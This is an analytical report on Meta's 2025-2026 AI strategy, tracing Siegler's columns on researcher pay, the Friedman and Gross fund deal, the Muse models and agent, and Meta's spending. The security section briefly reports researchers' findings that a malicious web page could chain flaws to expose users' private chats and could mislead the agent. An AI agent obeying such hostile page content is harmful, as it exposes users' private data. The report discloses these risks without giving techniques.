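Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in mid-June that none of his "best people" had accepted Meta's offers. After the memo, he told staff that Meta had hired "a few great people" but had gone a long way down its list. Siegler said he was not qualified to judge the researchers, but he thought Altman had played down the losses. Zuckerberg described the researchers in promotional terms, but he credited the group with work on most of OpenAI's recent models, and Zhao with helping to create ChatGPT and GPT-4.

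### The Friedman and Gross fund

Friedman and his investing partner, Daniel Gross, ran NFDG, a venture fund with stakes in AI startups. Huang and Weinberg reported in *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross* that Meta wanted to hire both men and buy out part of the fund. Siegler explained in *Meta Hackquires a VC Fund* that the fund's investors needed to be paid too, because they had invested with Friedman and Gross in particular and might sue if the two left. In return, Meta would get minority interests in the startups, without control over them or access to their private information.

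One of those startups was Safe Superintelligence, where Gross was chief executive. Zuckerberg had tried to acquire the company or hire its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and turned to Gross when Sutskever refused. Gross was therefore leaving Safe Superintelligence for a competitor that might end up indirectly owning part of it.

Siegler estimated what the two men would earn. The fund had raised $1.1 billion and invested about half, which he rounded to $500 million. Its holdings were reportedly worth four times their cost, or $2 billion, and Meta was buying up to 49% at that valuation, so it would pay roughly $1 billion. Managers of such funds normally keep part of the profit, known as carry, and Siegler guessed a rate of 25%. Meta's $1 billion would repay the $500 million invested and leave $500 million of profit. A quarter of that is $125 million, or $62.5 million each.

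His sums are correct up to this point, but he then valued the carry on the unsold half at another $250 million each, twice the amount he should have got from his figures. The unsold half was worth $1 billion, all of which would count as profit because the investors would already have their money back. The carry is a quarter of that, or $250 million for the two together and $125 million each. Siegler seems to have treated the full $500 million as still invested and worth four times as much, although half of it would have gone to Meta.

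Holdings that cost $500 million and are worth $2 billion have gained $1.5 billion, and 25% of that is $375 million, which confirms the correction. On his assumptions, Friedman and Gross would each get about $187.5 million, two-thirds of it still unrealized, not counting anything Meta added to persuade them.

### Bonuses, packages and refusals

The public argument over researchers' pay began in June 2025, when Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering many of his staff "$100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". At a staff meeting, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called this dishonest. He said that only a few leadership roles commanded such a premium, and that the sum combined several kinds of pay and was not a sign-on bonus.

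In *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, Siegler compared their statements with press reports. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* had found offers worth about $100 million in total. The Information had described cash bonuses of at least $10 million, plus at least as much in stock each year. Siegler concluded that the $100 million packages were real but signing bonuses of that size were unlikely, because someone paid everything up front could leave as soon as they were unhappy. This fits the reports better than either executive's version. He was harder on Bosworth, who had disputed the form of the payment while more or less admitting the amount.

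WIRED then reported larger offers, which Siegler discussed in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer* on 2 July. Meta had offered at least ten OpenAI employees up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year and that year's stock vesting immediately. Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, received a little under $24 million a year, about a third of the annual value of the largest offers. A source told WIRED that none of the people who had left OpenAI for Meta had received one of these offers.

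Siegler answered "No" the same day in "Can Meta Buy the Future of AI?" In the open paragraphs, he says the refusals are more remarkable than the money and look very bad for Meta, though he expects somebody to accept eventually. His claim that "everyone" had refused was strong for his evidence. WIRED's source had described the contracts of those who moved from OpenAI, and some people with larger offers may still have been deciding. About a month later, in "Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers", he changed the claim to almost everyone, "aside from one or two, perhaps".

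Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, refused to sell her startup, Thinking Machines Lab, to Meta. Zuckerberg then approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he offered one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could reach $1.5 billion over at least six years, if Tulloch earned top bonuses and Meta's shares did extraordinarily well. Tulloch refused. Meta called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", but Siegler did not believe the denial. He thought Tulloch's refusal was especially damaging because Tulloch had worked at Meta before and, by one account, had once stayed there for the money.

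According to the *Journal*, researchers who stayed at OpenAI thought it was closest to human-level AI, preferred a smaller company, and did not want their work to serve an advertising business. These views put Meta at a disadvantage. But Meta made its largest offers to the people who were hardest to recruit, including a founder with a large stake in his own company, so their refusals are weak evidence of how most researchers saw Meta. Its wider record was mixed, as it had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten.

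Tulloch, whose refusal was the most famous, did join Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of later *Journal* reporting. It is unclear from this account whether Meta raised its offer or Tulloch changed his mind about Thinking Machines.

Reports of the pay the eleven accepted are also mostly guesswork. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, suggests that Jiahui Yu, one of the seven from OpenAI, probably received $100 million. It bases this on his importance to the team and cites no contract.

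### Who has left

Yu announced on 14 August 2026 that he was leaving Meta after about 14 months to start a company. At most ten of the original eleven remain, and there seems to be no public count of how many of the others have left. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple, left for OpenAI in February, but he was not one of the eleven.

Tulloch resigned on 9 September, the day after Meta launched the Muse agent. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had put off his departure until the launch. *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* (Pearl, 2026) added that nobody knew why he was leaving or where he was going. Meta was still hiring from the same small group of researchers. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that it had just recruited Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder,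 who had returned to OpenAI earlier that year.

Siegler judged the first group of hackquisitions a disappointment in June 2026, after Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Four of Adept's five founders had left Amazon. Microsoft had moved Suleyman from its Copilot assistant to work on models, and Siegler could not tell what it had gained from Inflection. He considered the outcome of the Scale deal undecided, because the new team had shipped good models quickly but some people thought Wang's methods were damaging Meta from within. Friedman's role had changed more than once, and Gross was working on data centres and other infrastructure.

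Siegler exaggerated Google's loss of Shazeer by mistakenly writing, twice, that Google had paid the $2.7 billion less than a year earlier. The deal dates from August 2024, so Shazeer stayed for nearly two years, and Siegler acknowledged that Shazeer's work on Google's Gemini models during that time seemed to be going fairly well. In the same column, Siegler correctly wrote that the Adept deal, which came only weeks before Google's, was almost two years old.

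Departures are also an incomplete measure of these deals, because a researcher who improves a model and then leaves may still have been worth hiring. Leading researchers were changing jobs anyway. For example, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to found a startup. Siegler's explanation is that the deals may align incentives badly. This is plausible when founders receive much of their money early, but less so for Tulloch's reported package, which would have run for at least six years.

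### The costs to others, and the case for paying

Employees left behind in such deals have fared very differently. Those at Character.ai had two years of guaranteed payouts. Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, an AI coding startup, in 2025 after OpenAI's agreement to buy the company fell through. The remaining staff apparently got nothing until another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf. Siegler thought buyers often tried to treat such employees well, partly to avoid attention from Washington.

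Meta's offers also made it more expensive for other companies to keep their staff, and Bosworth said OpenAI was making counter-offers. At Meta, engineers on ordinary salaries learned that new colleagues might be earning hundreds of times as much, and Siegler suspected Altman of publicising the figures partly to make them resentful. In the summer of 2026, Siegler quoted a report in which an industry insider called the highly paid recruits he knew "mercenaries", and a Meta employee described very low morale among longer-serving staff. Siegler expected much of this discontent to fade if Meta succeeded.

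There is a good case for paying this much when a company is behind. Meta planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on data centres in 2025. A $300 million package over four years comes to $75 million a year, about 0.1% of that, and a researcher who made the hardware even slightly more productive could earn it back. The Scale deal cost about a fifth of the year's planned spending, but it gave Meta a stake in Scale and brought Wang in without months of regulatory delay. Siegler accepted the basic logic, writing that the pay would be "well worth it" if it got Meta back into the race and that Zuckerberg was not wrong to defend it.

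That is compatible with his "No", because a reasonable price can still fail to attract the right person. A company that is behind has to pay extra to people who would rather work for the leader, and some will refuse anyway. In 2026 the founder of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, also turned Zuckerberg down, and Siegler noted that Meta had offered the founder more money.

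## Whether the spending brought Meta back

The spending would bring Meta back only if it produced a frontier model, a product people chose to use, and a business that could pay for both. Siegler has not always distinguished between these. In July 2025 he was mostly asking whether Meta could catch up technically. By late August 2026 he thought Meta had nearly caught up and that a product people wanted would matter more.

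### Whether money is enough

Siegler came to this question through Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025. The model outperformed the other leading models on tests, although xAI had started from almost nothing a couple of years earlier. In *We're Seemingly Still in the "Throw Money At It" AI Era*, Siegler concluded that any company with the will and the resources could apparently still get back into the race. He admitted that a week earlier he might have said it was too late. He remained fairly sceptical about Meta's pay offers because he was unsure of the new team's cohesion and of Meta's focus.

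The worry about cohesion gained some support in December 2025, when *The New York Times* reported tension between Wang and two executives, Bosworth and chief product officer Chris Cox, who had each spent about 20 years at Meta. Siegler had said that Meta's spending brought it this kind of problem. Friction between an expensive newcomer and long-serving managers is hardly surprising, though, and MSL released its first model about four months later. In August 2026 Siegler quoted a *Fast Company* article in which an MSL employee said that staff saw Zuckerberg's talk of personal superintelligence as sloganeering rather than a plan for useful products.

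By mid-April 2026 Siegler had also withdrawn his conclusion about money. "Maybe You Can't Just Throw Money at AI" presented Meta and xAI as the two companies that had tried to do so and had failed so far. But he did not retract his claim that xAI had bought its way to the front. In *Serious About Computing?*, Siegler (2026) wrote that xAI had built a model from scratch as quickly as Meta and that this "hasn't really mattered". xAI had a good model but too few users. His two verdicts conflict less than their titles suggest, because he was judging test results in 2025 and demand in 2026.

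### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

In April 2026, Siegler cautiously welcomed Muse Spark in *Meta Sets the Table with Table Stakes AI*. Table stakes are the minimum needed to join a poker game, and he thought the model was good enough for Meta to compete with its rivals on a number of tasks. It was weak in coding, which he thought the other labs cared about most. He was impressed that Meta had built it in nine months, and he credited the company with being honest about the model's weaknesses. But Llama had also looked promising at first, so he wanted more evidence than Meta's own benchmarks.

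Zuckerberg has since more or less agreed with Siegler. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in October, which implies that the Spark models were not at the frontier. The Interconnects ranking from July is consistent with this, since it put a Chinese open-weight model above Muse Spark 1.1.

When Meta released Wonder, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Meta Back at the AI Frontier • Sora as a Startup* that the new models put Meta at the frontier, "or so they say". An outside test mostly supports Meta's claim. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. This tied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.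 However, the result is from mid-October, and such rankings quickly become outdated. Meta alone released four successive versions of its main model between July and October. The result is also specific to Wonder Full, which Meta offers only to subscribers of its coding tool.

Siegler's distrust of Meta's figures goes back to Llama 4, and Meta tried to answer that kind of doubt directly. People complain of "benchmaxxing" when a developer trains a model to do well on popular tests and it then disappoints on other work. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Wonder Full on tasks it had concentrated on in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when they had more computing power to reason with. Wonder Full also did better on those tasks than its score on the familiar ones would predict, based on Spark's results. Meta attributed this to a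 larger and stronger underlying model. The test is sensible, but Meta chose the tasks, and comparing two Meta models cannot show whether Wonder generalises as well as Claude or GPT.

Wonder also fits Siegler's description of Watermelon, which in July he called Meta's real attempt at the frontier. The file name of the picture above his October column includes the words "a massive watermelon", so he evidently connected the two, though that is not confirmation from Meta.

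### Prices, and the case for owning a model

Muse Spark 1.1 cost developers $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to the AI newsletter TheSequence. Bloomberg put the price at roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic advertised for their top models, and Zuckerberg said that some labs had very high margins. Siegler thought Meta's real advantage was its advertising business. OpenAI depended on money from investors, and even a $122 billion round would not make it self-sufficient. Meta could use its advertising profits to keep prices low, which would make it harder for OpenAI to raise its own prices.

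Siegler's argument works best if Meta was selling at or below cost, but a low price does not show that. He had himself called the first Spark "relatively svelte", and smaller models are cheaper to run. Wonder's price also weakens his argument, because Meta stopped undercutting the best models so deeply once it had one that could compete with them. SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, lists Wonder at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, in line with GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5. A job that uses a million tokens each way would cost $24 on Wonder, compared with $5.50 on Spark 1.1.

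Zuckerberg also told Bloomberg that Meta needed its own frontier model because a company has to shape the underlying technology to build the best products, and because he did not expect AI models to become interchangeable. His complaint about Anthropic was part of this argument, since a company that relied on suppliers might not get their best model. Siegler replied that Apple would say it was building exactly the product it wanted by paying Google to distil its models. He asked whether Meta could have done the same, but largely accepted Zuckerberg's point, given Meta's history with Apple.

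His Apple example became stronger in September, when Meta launched the Muse agent. Wonder was not yet out, and the agent attracted millions of users with models that Meta itself did not consider frontier models. A rented model might have worked just as well. But Meta offers a lot of free use of the agent, and a supplier would probably have charged it for every token.

### The Muse agent

In August Siegler was still waiting for what he called an "OpenClaw for Normies". Enthusiasts were buying small computers to run OpenClaw, the popular agent whose founder had turned Zuckerberg down. Siegler doubted that Meta would build a good version for everyone else, because it had lately struggled to produce popular products without buying them. Meta had tried to buy its way into agents too, acquiring the startup Manus in late 2025, but China forced it to undo the deal.

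Eight days after the launch, Siegler had changed his mind. In *Meta's Amusing Muse* (2026), he called the agent "pretty great" and said it was perhaps the first Meta product he had really liked using since Paper, an old Facebook app. He thought the design made the difference. An animated avatar shows when the agent is working, and an Ideas tab suggests tasks to people who don't know what to ask for. The agent also connects easily to Meta's own apps, Google's services and much of the data on an iPhone, though not to Apple's messages.

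The underlying technology is less unusual. Each user gets a virtual machine, in effect a small computer in Meta's cloud that keeps its files and settings between sessions. Reece (2026) pointed out in *Muse's mission* that OpenAI already provided something similar inside ChatGPT, but under a "Work" label that few people noticed. This supports Siegler's view that Meta had succeeded with the product more than with the model.

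In the subtitle of his column, Siegler asked whether Meta could keep people using Muse. The start was slow by Meta's standards. Newton (2026), in *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?*, compared a report of just over 500,000 users in the first week with Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, which had reached 100 million in five days. Use then grew quickly, and by about the beginning of October more than 3 million people were giving the agent at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. On 21 October Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, and that about a quarter of the people who had set up the agent used it every day, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. That comes to around 2.5 million daily users.

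Those are good figures for a six-week-old product, but it is too early to settle his question with them. Many of the accounts were only a few weeks old, and Meta was promoting the agent heavily. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that the agent accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. Sensor Tower estimated seven-day US retention at 30%.

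Some critics doubt that most people have enough work for an agent. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, finds agents tiresome because they constantly need new tasks, approvals and checking. He can more easily imagine managers using one than members of the general public. In *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, Heer (2026) says his own to-do list was mostly household chores and repairs, which software cannot do.

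Meta has already designed a device for the agent, the Muse Charm, which resembles a smartwatch without a strap and shows the user's animated assistant on its screen. In *The M-pire Strikes Back*, published in September, Siegler (2026) called it "perhaps two-times-too-cute". In the preview of his 3 December column, he said it looked cute but asked whether people would buy it. His doubt is reasonable, since anyone with a phone can already use the agent on it.

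### Security

An agent that can read someone's email and spend their money needs more trust than a social network does, and Siegler acknowledged that many people distrust or hate Meta. On launch day Meta published Sheasha (2026), *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, a long account of the agent's protections, but outside researchers soon found weaknesses.

Patrick Wardle, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in the Mac app on 21 September. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day*, explained that malware already on the computer could change a hidden setting, redirect the app's dictation traffic and then capture the token that proves a user's identity to the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone. Meta removed the setting within a day, though companies still had no central way to see what employees' agents could reach. A few days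 later, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) described another flaw, which could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine.

In the most worrying report, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, published in November, Fadilpašić (2026) wrote that researchers had found a chain of flaws through which one malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. Wardle's attack needed an already infected computer, whereas agents routinely visit unfamiliar web pages. None of these reports describes criminals using the flaws. Zuckerberg has promised a "Confidential VM" that would stop even Meta from seeing what users keep there, but it would not necessarily stop a malicious page from misleading the agent.

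### Who pays for it

In *Meta's Inevitable Cloud*, Siegler argued in July 2026 that investors disliked Meta's AI spending because it brought in no direct income, and that a cloud business would ease both this problem and Meta's dependence on advertising. He pointed to Google, which took years to learn how to sell to businesses but by then earned about $20 billion a quarter from its cloud, nearly a fifth of its revenue. He also cited xAI, which, after merging with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had sold computing capacity to the coding startup Cursor and then to Anthropic and Google.

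Siegler had expected Meta to start a cloud business for months. According to ABI Research's *Code, Spark, Glimmer & Compute*, Zuckerberg had said in May that one was "definitely on the table". Bloomberg then reported that Meta was planning a cloud business that might run AI models for customers, rent out raw computing power, or do both. Meta's shares rose nearly 10% on the news. Siegler thought investors had welcomed Google's results and disliked Meta's, even though Meta's core business was doing better, because Google was already earning money from its AI investment. Stratechery's *Meta AI* supports this explanation.

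Siegler was less convincing when he wrote that Meta, like xAI, had built more capacity than it could use. In the same column he mentioned that Google had told Meta to cut back its use of Google's computers, which is hard to reconcile with Meta having spare capacity. It also illustrates the dependence on suppliers that Zuckerberg feared. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), in *Meta Compute*, rejected talk of overcapacity. They reported that Meta had contracted for more than 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the first half of 2026, and they expected its capital spending in 2027 to be "shockingly high".

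Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026. Newton noted that this was more than the roughly $85 billion Meta's virtual-reality division had lost since 2021. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that third-quarter capital spending was nearly double that of a year earlier.

Advertising can pay for this for now, but rising costs are reducing Meta's profit margin. Veiga reported that third-quarter profit more than tripled to $9.86 billion, though a tax charge of nearly $16 billion in the previous year's figure exaggerates the increase. Expenses rose 68% to $51.6 billion, including $9.9 billion for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without the settlement, expenses would have risen about 36%, still faster than revenue, and Meta's operating margin would have fallen from about 40% to 35%. Much of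 the cost of the new data centres will appear in later expenses, because companies spread it over the years they use the equipment.

Siegler wrote in September that Meta seemed to have found its next big thing, but was spending so much that nobody could be sure of the payoff for several years. Zuckerberg plans to keep the agent free for most people, take a small fee from purchases made through it, and charge heavy users. Siegler noticed that Zuckerberg had left himself room to add advertising. In October Zuckerberg predicted that the agent would eventually earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which he put at several hundred dollars a year. Meta's third-quarter revenue works out at only about $70 a year per daily user worldwide, so he was presumably thinking of richer markets such as the US.

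People would have to shop a lot through the agent for Meta to earn much from fees alone. If Meta took 3%, it would earn $300 a year from someone who spent $10,000 through the agent, or made fifty purchases of $200. Heer also points out that using the agent on Amazon breaks Amazon's terms of service. Even if each of the first 10 million account holders brought in $300 a year, the total would be $3 billion, about 2% of the capital spending planned for 2026. Zuckerberg says Meta is building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years, and expects to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient.
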